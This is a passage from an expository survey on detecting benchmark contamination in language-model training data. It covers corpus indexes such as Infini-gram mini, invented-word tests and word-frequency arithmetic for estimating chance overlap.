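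The pipelines above scan an entire corpus for a fixed set of benchmarks. A test author who wants to try new questions needs an index they can search repeatedly. Xu and colleagues built one, Infini-gram mini, for 45.6 terabytes of text: the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025.

The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word *banana*, the sorted entries are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the list, so one can count them without reading the whole text. For example, *ana* occurs twice in *banana* because two adjacent entries, *ana* and *anana*, begin with it.

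The drawback of a suffix array is its size. It takes about five bytes for each character of text, so an index of a large crawl would be several times larger than the crawl. Xu and colleagues used a compressed alternative from genetics research called an FM-index, which keeps only every 32nd entry of the array and works out the rest from a rearranged, compressed copy of the text. Their index is 44% of the size of the original text. Searches are slower than with a full array but still practical. Counting a 50-character string takes between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds, depending on the corpus. Building the index took the equivalent of 50 days on one large machine. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one such machine, or 19 hours if 1,500 machines shared the work.

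To check a test item, they take every 50-character substring that starts at the beginning of a word. If $S$ is the set of these substrings, the share found in the corpus is

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{I}\big[\mathrm{count}(s) > 0\big]}{|S|}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the substring occurs at least once and 0 otherwise. An item is clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. They search for the question, or for the passage in a reading test, and leave out the answer, because an answer such as a number or a single option would match all over the web.

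Suppose the *garrulous* question is written with its options in one sentence: "Which word is closest in meaning to garrulous: talkative, hungry, careful or pale?" This sentence has 82 characters. A 50-character substring can start at any of the first six words, from *Which* to *meaning*, but no later, because only 49 characters are left from the start of *to*. So $|S| = 6$, and the item is dirty if the corpus contains at least five of these substrings.

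| What a web page contains | Substrings found | $\eta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 6 of 6 | 100% | dirty |
| The same, but starting with a small *w* | 5 of 6 | 83% | dirty |
| The same, with *pale* moved to second place among the options | 2 of 6 | 33% | suspicious |
| The same, with a question mark in place of the colon | 0 of 6 | 0% | clean |

Infini-gram mini searches the raw text without normalising case or punctuation, and all six substrings include the colon after *garrulous*, so changing that one character makes a leaked question look clean. In a longer question, the same change would affect only some of the substrings. Without its options, the question has 46 characters and therefore no 50-character substrings, so the formula gives no result. An author would have to search for the whole question as a single string.

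### What the searches found

Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items from the larger ones, and found what they call non-trivial contamination in 12. They publish the results in an online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, and have added later crawls to it. Others can submit a benchmark for checking. The table gives the bulletin's percentages of dirty items for nine of the benchmarks. For the six crawls from January to June 2025, the table shows only the lowest and highest rates. A few of the bulletin's percentages differ from those in the paper, by up to 1.5 points.

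| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest 2025 crawl | Highest 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 (February) | 13.5 (January) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 (March) | 11.9 (January) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 (June) | 30.2 (February) |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 (April) | 33.0 (February) |
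| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 (April) | 74.2 (May) |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 (February) | 40.0 (April and May) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 (April) | 2.7 (June) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (three crawls) | 0.6 (three crawls) |
| WinoGrande (everyday puzzles) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (all six) | 0.0 (all six) |

The highest figure for DCLM-baseline, 40.1% for SQuAD, is less alarming than it looks because the search was for the Wikipedia passages that SQuAD asks about, not the questions.

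Rates for the same benchmark can also change abruptly from one crawl to the next. GSM8K's rate was 0.7% in April, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. A single page can have a large effect when it contains all or much of a test. In the January crawl, most of the GSM8K matches came from one derived dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its creators had put errors into the solutions to test whether models could spot them, so it did not contain the correct answers. The 40% rate for AIME 2024 represents 12 of its 30 problems. Xu and colleagues traced a match to a mathematics site that publishes the exams with solutions.

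The 80% threshold also misses a good deal of partial overlap. In DCLM-baseline, none of the 1,000 HellaSwag items were dirty, but 341 were suspicious. In the January crawl, 188 of the 880 problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were suspicious. Authors who use such an index to screen candidate questions can drop the suspicious ones too, since they can write replacements.

To see what a dirty item had matched, Xu and colleagues looked up its rarest 50-character substring and retrieved the text around it. The reasoning is the same as for the exemption of common strings, since the rarest substring is the most likely to lead to a real copy.

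Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets in which each question has at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They used a stricter definition, counting an item as contaminated only if all of its parts occurred in the same document. They did not find 67 of the test sets, but some of the other 15 had very high rates of contamination. RedPajama, an open corpus of about a trillion tokens, contained every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect. Contamination is evidently concentrated in certain tests, which is a good reason to search for a particular test instead of assuming a typical rate.

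### From a searched crawl to a model's training data

One objection to searching Common Crawl is that no developer trains on it exactly as it comes, so a page found in the crawl may be missing from a model's training data. Search Engine Journal cites a Mozilla audit which found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data "in some form". That form varies a lot with how the text is extracted and filtered. Gowtham and colleagues extracted text from the same 10,000 crawl files with different tools and got 279.5 billion tokens from one and 136.7 billion from another. After filtering, they kept 50 billion tokens of English from a December 2025 crawl, while the pipeline behind DCLM-baseline kept 40 billion from the same crawl.

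The reverse also happens, because developers add text from other sources. HumanEval hardly appears in the crawls above, yet ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of it word for word when Qin and colleagues tested it. The model presumably learned it from somewhere else, such as a code repository. The search may also have missed some copies in the crawls, because it requires an exact match and extracting text from a web page can change the spacing of code. In either case, the Common Crawl search was a poor guide to what this model had seen.

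The objection has less force for open models. T5, a Google model from 2019, trained on C4, and the Pythia models trained on the Pile, so searching those corpora means searching the actual training data. Only the developer can search a closed model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers should publish the overlap between their training data and the tests on which they report scores. Until they do, outsiders who search public crawls are searching a substitute for the training data. Those crawls are still more relevant than a word frequency list, because they at least show whether a question was on the web for a developer to collect.

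A search is also valid only for the snapshots it covers. Someone who had checked GSM8K only against the April 2025 crawl would have called it nearly clean. But developers usually merge many crawls, and an item needs to be in only one of them to end up in the merged corpus. One of the six 2025 crawls contained 74.2% of the GSM8K sample, and the other five each contained 7.3% or less, so a corpus that combined all six without filtering would contain at least 74.2%. Authors who report a search should therefore name the snapshots, string length and thresholds, because "not found in Common Crawl" is too vague to check.

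The hardest problem is that publishing a test can undo the search. Even if an author searches every available crawl and drops every question that turns up, a crawler may collect the remaining questions a month after they go online. Common Crawl added 2.10 billion pages in June 2026 alone. AIME 2024 and GPQA were absent from the Pile and DCLM-baseline only because both corpora end before the tests came out, and some of the tests' questions were in the first 2025 crawl that Xu and colleagues searched. Uploading unreleased questions to a public search service can also expose them, so it is safer to run the search privately.

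After publication, the author can search new crawls and replace questions as they leak, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare. Otherwise, developers have to remove the test from each new corpus, and they can do that only for tests they know about.

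## The case for invented words

Inventing test words is the only way to ensure that a model has not already seen them. If a word did not exist before the test, no earlier text contains its plural or past tense, so a model that produces the right form must have worked it out from other words.

The psychologist Jean Berko used invented words in 1958 to test whether children know grammatical rules. She showed children a creature called a wug, then two of the creatures, and asked them to finish a sentence about the pair. Children who said *wugs* could not have been repeating a plural they had heard. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words for the same reason, to rule out memorisation as an explanation for a model's correct answers.

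If a model's training corpus is open, authors can also check that their invented words are absent from it. Choosing rare words does not guarantee this absence. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how models turn adjectives into nouns ending in *-ity* or *-ness*. They generated 200 adjectives, such as *cormasive* and *friquish*, and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the two possible nouns for each occur in the Pile, the corpus used to train their main model, GPT-J.

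### How authors make the words

The simplest method is to change a letter or two in a real word. For a test of plurals, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) changes the first consonant, turning *hospital* into *rospital* and *torpedo* into *forpedo*. Such words are easy to pronounce, but the original is also easy to recognise.

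Another method is to recombine parts of syllables. A syllable can have an onset (the consonants before the vowel), a nucleus (the vowel) and a coda (the consonants after it). The documentation for Wuggy, a widely used generator, gives the example of *bup*, which takes its onset from *bat*, its nucleus from *fun* and its coda from *ship*. Longer words have billions of possible combinations, too many to sort through. Wuggy (Keuleers and Brysbaert, 2010) avoids the search by starting from a real word and generating only strings with a similar syllable structure and similar transitions between the parts. For example, it produces *tosicolter* from *helicopter*.

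A third method builds words letter by letter. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, chose each letter $x$ according to the two letters before it, $a$ and $b$:

$$P_T(x \mid ab) \propto c(abx)^{1/T}$$

Here $c(abx)$ is the number of times $x$ follows $ab$ in a list of known words. A lower $T$ favours common sequences more strongly. At $T = 0.3$, which they used to get very English-looking words, a letter that follows $ab$ twice as often as another is about ten times as likely to be chosen. Their results include *plation* and *noment*.

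### How authors screen them

Generators sometimes produce real words by accident. One of the five words that Wuggy's documentation lists for *border* is *berber*, the name of a North African people and their languages.

Ku and Pierrehumbert trained small models on 10 million or 100 million words, either as ordinary text or as phonemes, the speech sounds of a language. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a real word than to an invented one. They had to screen the invented words especially carefully because the phonemic models were trained without spelling. A word like *nale* would spoil the test for these models because it sounds the same as *nail*.

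They therefore rejected a candidate if its spelling occurred in the training vocabulary or its pronunciation matched that of any word in the corpus, ignoring differences in stress or vowel length. The pronunciation check alone removed 5,256 candidates.

| Type of pair | Example | Candidates rejected for pronunciation | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word is a single subword token | *pencil*, *blaver* | 959 | 967 |
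| Real word is several subword tokens | *reissued*, *pophini* | 1,053 | 1,162 |
| Invented word has the more typical sounds | *gestalt*, *plation* | 3,244 | 2,000 |

The last group probably lost the most candidates because strings made of very common sound sequences are often real words. A separate filter checked the real words against two reference lists and rejected 38,601 of the 82,548 types in the corpus (47%), including web artifacts such as *https*.

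Ku and Pierrehumbert trained their own models, so they could check all of the training data. For a closed model, an author can only search public corpora, where short invented words will often appear. *Dar* and *cas*, both on Wuggy's list for *car*, almost certainly occur in any large crawl as names or abbreviations.

Some authors also exclude words that are merely close to real ones. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, studied which senses and body movements people associate with invented words, so a resemblance to a real word could have distorted their results. They generated ten Wuggy candidates for each of 63,975 real words and compared them with a large dictionary. They applied three exclusion rules:

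- **Edit distance:** they dropped any candidate that one added, deleted or replaced letter would turn into a dictionary word.
- **Shared stems:** they dropped candidates built on the stem of a real word, as *gardenness* would be.
- **Homophones:** they dropped candidates that sound like a real word, as *fotograf* would.

The first rule would exclude *rospital* and most of the other English words in the plural test, so how strict the screening should be depends on whether resemblance to real words would affect the answer.

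The expected answers also need to be screened against real words. For *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) generated 200 German nouns but kept only 174, because the plurals of the others clashed with existing German words.

### A plural test in four languages

Pantelidou and colleagues wrote 30 items in each of four languages, English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. Half the items used invented words of two syllables and half used words of three. Every item put its word, such as *sottle*, into the same short story, in which one sottle appears in a garden and another joins it the next day. Forty native speakers of each language and six models had to supply the plural.

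BERT, an older model designed to fill in missing words, got almost everything wrong. The other five, including ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek and Grok 3, did about as well as people overall and better than people in English. Four of them scored 100% in Spanish.

The researchers wanted to know whether the models' accuracy depended more on a language's grammatical complexity or on its number of speakers, which they used as a rough measure of how much training text exists.

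| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | Human accuracy | Models' rank, without BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

The number of speakers was a better predictor than complexity. Pantelidou and colleagues compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of statistical fit on which lower is better, and found 277.9 for speakers and 290.7 for complexity. With only four languages, this is weak evidence for a general rule. The items also differed in difficulty. Some English items resembled words with irregular plurals, so both people and models sometimes gave *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, by analogy with *fungi*.

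Inventing words removes exposure to the tested word, but the result suggests that a model trained on more text in the language still has an advantage, because its training data contains more examples of the pattern.

### Similar real words

A model may replace an invented word with a real one. When Weissweiler and colleagues asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT for the past tenses of *blus* and *fride*, it answered *blushed* and *fried*. They called this real word bias. Both wrong answers are correct past tenses of other verbs, so they don't show that the model cannot form the past tense.

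The bias does not affect every test. In the plural test, some people wrote *computer* for *fomputer*, but the models made no such substitutions. Weissweiler and colleagues made their English items from irregular verbs of two to five letters, and such short words may be easier to confuse with real ones.

Real words can also influence answers that look correct. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J preferred *pepulativeness* to *pepulativity*, although most of the real *-lative* adjectives they counted form nouns with *-ity*. A likely reason is the similar word *manipulativeness*, which occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, while *manipulativity* occurs 26 times.

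To test this explanation, they compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs, one that learns rules and one that follows the most similar known words. For adjectives ending in *-ous*, the best similarity-based version agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule-based version 65.7%. For *-ive*, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%. The two programs did equally well on the more regular endings *-able* and *-ish*, so correct answers there could not show whether a model was using a rule or an analogy.

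An invented word prevents a model from recalling the answer itself, but the model can still rely on similar words it has memorised. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model can extend a pattern to new words, but much weaker evidence that it has learned a rule.

Resemblance to real words causes a different problem when a model must tell real words from invented ones. Ku and Pierrehumbert examined 17,706 pairs from BabySLM, an existing test built with Wuggy's method. In 70.3% of them, the real word had the more typical sequences of three sounds, so a model could score about 70% by choosing the more typical sequences, without having learned any words. When they used pairs in which the invented word had the more typical sequences, such as *gestalt* and *plation*, their own models scored between 39.6% and 50.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

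### Unusual subword tokens

Tokenizers usually split invented words into pieces, as they do rare words, and the pieces may or may not be informative. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives two Italian-like examples. GPT-4o splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, a real Italian ending that means "small", but it splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which suggests a meaning.

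In one study, five models judged which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word, and their answers were compared with those of 60 Italian speakers. Agreement ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one result was significantly better than chance. A much simpler program, which represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, reached 66.3%. The models did somewhat better when the two options were real words.

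Chen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, tokenization and a shortage of Italian training text. Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant difference in ChatGPT's accuracy between invented words split into more tokens and those split into fewer. Splitting may matter more for judging meaning than for adding an ending, but these studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid splitting by inserting an invented word directly as an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, created 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words and inserted them into three small open models. When they varied only the component that distinguishes words starting with a vowel sound from words starting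 with a consonant sound, the models' preference shifted from *a* to *an*. No training text could have contained these "words", but they have no spelling, so the method cannot test anything that depends on how a word is written.

### After publication

An invented word is no longer new once the test that uses it is online. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) mention an earlier study that tested language models on translations of Berko's original 23 items, more than sixty years after she published them. Pantelidou and colleagues have put their full test in a public repository, and Ku and Pierrehumbert planned to release theirs on GitHub.

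Publication may even do more harm to a test of invented words than to one of real words. A model that knows *garrulous* probably learned it from ordinary text. If *cormasive* appeared in its training data, the source was probably the test or a discussion of it, so the data likely also included the question and perhaps the answer.

Leaks are easier to find with invented words, however, since searching for one distinctive word may be enough. Replacements are also easy to make when the answer follows a regular pattern, because the author can run the generator again. The question format will still be familiar, though.

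### What invented words can test

An invented word cannot replace *garrulous* in a vocabulary question, because no option would be correct. An author can define the word in the prompt, but the question then tests whether the model can use that definition.

Ismayilzada and colleagues tested models on invented roots in Turkish and Finnish, where a word can carry several suffixes. They gave models a root and a jumbled set of suffixes and asked for the complete word. They defined each invented root with a real one. GPT-4's accuracy was about 10 points lower with invented roots than with real ones, while people's accuracy fell by 3 points in Turkish and 1.7 in Finnish. GPT-4 may have memorised some of the real forms or had trouble with the unfamiliar roots themselves, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

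Invented words can also be useful because they have no established meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the content words in sentences with Wuggy words and keeps the grammatical words and their order. This removes most of the meaning while preserving the structure, so researchers can study the two separately.

Invented words can still carry associations. Gupta and colleagues asked 281 students to choose which of seven invented words best fitted a particular sense or part of the body. A program trained on ratings of real words predicted their choices better than chance for 6 of the 11 categories. Its suggestions for hearing included *crilollering*.

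Even questions about grammar may have more than one acceptable answer. English speakers gave *veeded*, *ved* and *vode* as past tenses of the invented verb *veed*, so Weissweiler and colleagues accepted any of the five most common human answers. The average Tamil speaker's answers matched the others' only 43.85% of the time. Authors who invent words for such patterns need to collect human answers first, which makes leaked items more work to replace.

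Invented words are therefore better than rare real words for testing whether a model can extend a regular pattern, such as the English plural or the choice between *a* and *an*. They are no use for testing knowledge of established meanings, stock phrases like *commit a crime*, or irregular forms like *went*.

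## Whether rarer words mean less overlap

Choosing rarer words reduces overlap with a training corpus mainly for strings of two or three words. A large corpus will contain almost any single word, even a rare one, but a whole test question will almost never appear in it by chance, even if the words are common. We can use Zipf values to estimate roughly where the effect begins and ends.

### Single words

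Ten trillion words is a realistic size for a pretraining corpus. *Apertus* (2025), for example, reports experiments on a version of an open model that had already trained on 10 trillion subword tokens. A Zipf value of $z$ means $10^z$ occurrences per billion words, and ten trillion is 10,000 billion, so the expected number of occurrences is

$$E = 10^4 \times 10^z = 10^{z+4}$$

A word with a Zipf value of 3 should occur about ten million times. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a test of English grammar, uses words with values as low as 1.2, which should still occur about 160,000 times each. A word would need a Zipf value below −4 to have an expected count below one. Frequency lists can't include such words, because the lists come from much smaller corpora.

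A word that is nearly absent from a small corpus can be common in a large one. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) sorts its test words by how often they occur in small training corpora. Its examples of verbs that occur only once in 100 million words include *codify* and *yammer*. At that rate, each would occur about 100,000 times in ten trillion words. Ordinary words appear even in much smaller training sets. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found at least 99.98% of the words in ARC-Easy, a school science test, in training sets of 60 billion tokens.

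Choosing rarer words can reduce overlap more in languages with less text online, especially if the answer is one particular form of a word. Suppose a model's training data includes ten billion words of Greek. A word with a Zipf value of $z$ is then expected to occur $10^{z+1}$ times, so a verb with a value of 2 should occur about 1,000 times, spread over its many forms. A form that makes up 1% of the verb's occurrences should appear about ten times, and a form ten times rarer only once. Perros and colleagues ask for particular forms in their Greek test, so by preferring rarer verbs they may well have included some answers that a model has never seen. This is much less likely in English, which has few forms per verb and a vast amount of text.

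### Two words, three words and whole questions

A word with a Zipf value of $z$ fills any given position in a text with probability $10^{z-9}$. If words occurred independently of each other, the expected number of times that $k$ particular words appear in a row in ten trillion words would be

$$E = 10^{13} \prod_{i=1}^{k} 10^{z_i-9}$$

| Length of the string | All words at Zipf 5 | All words at Zipf 4 | All words at Zipf 3 |
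|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 billion | 100 million | 10 million |
| Two words | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Three words | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Four words | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000001 |

Rarity makes a practical difference in the second and third rows. For two-word combinations, using words at Zipf 3 instead of Zipf 5 would reduce the expected number of chance matches from 100,000 to ten. The number would fall below one only if the two Zipf values added up to less than 5. With four words, chance matches are already unlikely at Zipf 5, so using rarer words makes little difference.

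Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, turn this kind of estimate into a test for coincidence. If a string has probability $p$ at each position and the corpus has $n$ words, the string occurs at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

They treat a match as too unlikely to be chance if this is below 5%. In a corpus of ten trillion words, $p$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Three words at Zipf 5 have a joint probability of $10^{-12}$, which is too high, so a match would need a fourth such word, which lowers the probability to $10^{-16}$.

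Most test questions are longer than four words. Even if each of the eight words in the *garrulous* question appeared once per thousand words, the question's expected count would be $10^{-11}$. Replacing *garrulous* with a word ten times rarer would lower this to $10^{-12}$, which makes no practical difference.

The replacement also leaves five of the question's six 3-grams unchanged, because only "meaning to garrulous" contains the tested word. Kim found that other benchmarks also consist mostly of common words, so replacing only the rarer words changes a small part of each item.

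The multiplication no longer applies once somebody posts a question on a website, because a crawl can then collect it however rare its words are.

### Where independence fails

Real words do not occur independently, so the formula's errors can be enormous. *Wreak*, for example, is usually followed by *havoc*. If a word at Zipf 3 always came before the same noun, also at Zipf 3, the pair would occur ten million times in ten trillion words, but the formula would predict ten. Topics have a similar effect, because a page that mentions one kidney disease is likely to mention others. Technical terms are common in low frequency bands, so the formula may badly underestimate how often two rare words appear together.

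Looking up a phrase in a frequency list can produce the opposite error. Many test authors get Zipf values from *wordfreq*, a Python library. Speer explains in its documentation that the library assumes the words in a phrase often appear together. It gives *owl-flavored* a Zipf value of 3.3, which would mean about 20 million occurrences in ten trillion words. Speer warns that such estimates are far too high for unusual combinations. An author who needs the frequency of a phrase has to count it in a corpus index.

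In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how quickly chance overlap disappears in real text as strings get longer. They searched the Pile, which has 334 billion subword tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. About 95% of the two-token strings occurred there, but only 2% of the ten-token strings. The longest matching string ending at a given token averaged 4.7 tokens.

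Overlap therefore falls quickly with length, but more slowly than the formula predicts. If tokens were independent and each had a probability of one in a hundred, a string of ten would have practically no chance of recurring in the Pile. When measuring how much of a song or book occurs in a corpus, *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) likewise ignores strings shorter than five words, because they often match by coincidence.

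Merrill and colleagues then searched the Pile's training set for documents from its validation set, which its creators had kept separate. A quarter of these documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Merrill and colleagues attribute this overlap to contamination because they would expect almost every string of 23 or more tokens to be new. The newer documents came from only two kinds of source, so the samples are not perfectly matched. But duplicated documents are a far more plausible explanation for 50-token matches than differences in word frequency.

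Oh and colleagues found similar evidence when they searched the Pile and OpenWebText for 158 reading passages from five psychology datasets. They estimated the probability of each match with a model that takes the preceding four words into account, which allows for many set phrases. Only Provo had passages that occurred in full in both corpora. It consists of short extracts from news articles, science magazines and fiction, and much of that text was already online. Most of the heavily overlapping passages had fewer than ten copies, so a long match can be clear evidence of copying even when it is rare in the corpus.

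### When a few documents inflate a count

These calculations depend on accurate Zipf values. A raw count can be misleading if a few documents use a word very often. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, calls this the "whelk" problem, a name he takes from the linguist Adam Kilgarriff. Few texts are about whelks, but one that is will use the word in nearly every sentence.

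On his web page *Robust frequency lists*, Sharoff notes that *gastric* and *desirable* are almost equally frequent in the British National Corpus, with 2,085 and 2,084 occurrences, but that *gastric* appears in only 70 documents, compared with 975 for *desirable*. Many of the occurrences of *gastric* come from a gastroenterology journal that makes up less than 0.8% of the corpus. Other collections have similar oddities. *Texas* is more frequent than *car* in Gigaword, a collection of news text, and *pomeranian* is more frequent than *hypothetical* in the copy of Wikipedia used to train BERT.

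Some bursts have nothing to do with normal language use. In ukWac, a crawl of British websites, *nigritude* is unusually frequent because a 2004 contest challenged people to get their pages to the top of Google's results for the meaningless phrase *nigritude ultramarine*. In OpenWebText, the programming term *stdclass* is at about the same rank as *percentage*.

Sharoff's remedy is to limit how much each document can contribute:

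$$r_i = \min\big(c_i,\; n_i \times (\mathrm{huberM}(p_i) + k\,S_n(p_i))\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the word's count in document $i$ and $n_i$ is the document's length. $\mathrm{huberM}$ estimates the word's typical share of the text in documents that contain it, and $S_n$ estimates how much that share varies. A few extreme documents have little effect on either estimate. The constant $k$, usually 2.24, sets how far above the typical share a document can go before the excess is discarded. Adding up the $r_i$ gives the adjusted count.

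The adjustment reduces the frequency of *desirable* from 2,084 to 1,858, but that of *gastric* from 2,085 to 154. This lowers the Zipf value of *gastric* by 1.1, enough to move it from a band of common words to one of fairly rare words.

The adjusted count is a better guide to how common a word is likely to be in another corpus, so it is more useful when the training data is unavailable. If the list comes from the training corpus itself, the raw count is more useful because it gives the number of times the word occurred there, including bursts. Outsiders can't see bursts in a closed corpus, so a word that is rare in every public list could still be frequent in the training data.

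### Subtitles, web text and the end of wordfreq's updates

Lists also differ because people use different words in speech and in writing. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites Hayes and Ahrens's 1988 counts of English words outside the 10,000 most common. Newspapers, magazines and books for adults contained 53 to 68 such words per thousand, compared with 23 in prime-time television and 17 in conversations between college graduates.

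By those figures, words of this kind are two to three times as frequent in print as on television, a difference of 0.4 to 0.5 on the Zipf scale. Subtitles may therefore make a word look rarer than it is in a training corpus. The Greek test takes its frequencies from subtitles, so some of its words just below 3 could be above 3 in web text. The size of this shift is uncertain because the figures are for English and the web also contains much informal writing.

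The wordfreq library combines up to eight kinds of source, including subtitles, books, news and web text. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. This is a sensible way to keep a spike in one source from distorting the estimate. But if a word is common only on the web, the method discards the web frequency, which is probably the most relevant to how often a model has seen the word.

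The data in wordfreq ends in about 2021, and its creator, Robyn Speer, does not expect to update it again. Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* reported the decision in September 2024. Her main reason, according to her notice, which Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, is that the web now contains so much text written by language models that she doubts anyone has reliable information about how people have used words since 2021. Her example is *delve*, which ChatGPT used so much that its overall frequency rose about tenfold. She adds that Twitter (now X) and Reddit no longer offer free access to the data she used, and that she does not want her work to benefit generative AI.

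Test authors still use the library. White and Arase took their Zipf values from it in 2026, as did Singh and colleagues. If a word has become ten times as frequent since 2021, its listed value is one point too low, and an author could choose it as a rare word even though it is fairly common in recent crawls. Probably few words have changed as much as *delve*, but test authors cannot tell from the library which ones have.

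### Words with a frequency of zero

A zero in a frequency list can mean that a word is very rare or does not exist. The large wordfreq lists include only words that occur at least once per 100 million words (a Zipf value of 1), and the library returns 0 for everything else by default. A real word just below the limit therefore gets the same value as a random string of letters, even though it could occur nearly 100,000 times in ten trillion words.

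The problem is worse in languages for which the library has only a small list, because small lists stop at a Zipf value of 3. Speer provides large lists for 14 languages, but Greek isn't one of them, so a Greek word that gets a 0 could still occur nearly once per million words. Authors also can't average a zero with the other values, because it isn't a measurement. The documentation suggests replacing it with the lowest value on the list, which avoids an artificial gap between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether the word exists.

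Singh and colleagues studied whether compressed language models can still define rare words, using 429 English words such as *pusillanimous* and *recondite*. They first tried lists drawn from existing databases but found them too noisy, so they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write the list. This created a risk that Gemini had made up some of the words.

The median Zipf value was 2.34 and the highest was 3.81, so the words were rare by most standards. Six of the 429 words had a value of 0. Singh and colleagues found all six in both WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and web2, a public-domain dictionary word list. Across the whole list, they found 425 words in WordNet, 420 in web2 and 423 with a nonzero frequency. Every word met at least one of these three criteria.

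This is good evidence that the words are real, and it is easy to repeat, but it does not show how often the six occur in any training corpus. By the calculation above, even the median word on the list should occur about two million times in ten trillion words.

### Asking a language model for the frequency

An author might ask a model which words are rare, since models learn from so much text. *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a page on English-Corpora.org, tested two older models, GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, against a list of 60,000 words from the billion-word Corpus of Contemporary American English.

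The models were fairly good at judging the frequency of words they were given. They had to sort 25 adjectives into five frequency levels, with five adjectives from around each of the ranks 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04. Random guesses would be off by about 1.6.

The models did much worse when they were asked to supply words for a given rank. GPT-4o missed by an average of about 18,800 places and Gemini by about 16,100. All 25 of GPT-4o's words were more common than requested, as were 22 of Gemini's. For rank 50,000, GPT-4o suggested *volatile* (rank 7,828) and Gemini suggested *ubiquitous* (rank 8,603). An author who relied on these models for rare words would often have got words of medium frequency.

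Newer models may do better. When Singh and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for rare words, it produced none with a Zipf value of 4 or above, but they did not ask for words at a particular rank. A model can suggest only words it has learned, so its lists probably omit the words that appear least in its training data.

*Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting* (Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo, 2024) found that models' estimates of word familiarity correlate strongly with people's ratings. Such estimates could help an author avoid words that human raters would not know. But familiarity doesn't measure how often a word appears in text, since people know many words they seldom see in print.

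### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the frequency band of a test's words and measured how much of the finished items occurs in a training corpus. The conclusion that frequency selection has little effect on whole items therefore rests on the arithmetic and on studies of the recurrence of long strings.

*FreqBLiMP* comes closest. White and Arase took 67 kinds of sentence pair from an existing grammar test, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each kind, they generated 1,000 pairs in each of three word-frequency bands, with Zipf values of 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2. They changed the nouns, verbs and adjectives but kept the grammatical contrast. For example, the passive pairs include "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" in the common band and "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" in the rarest.

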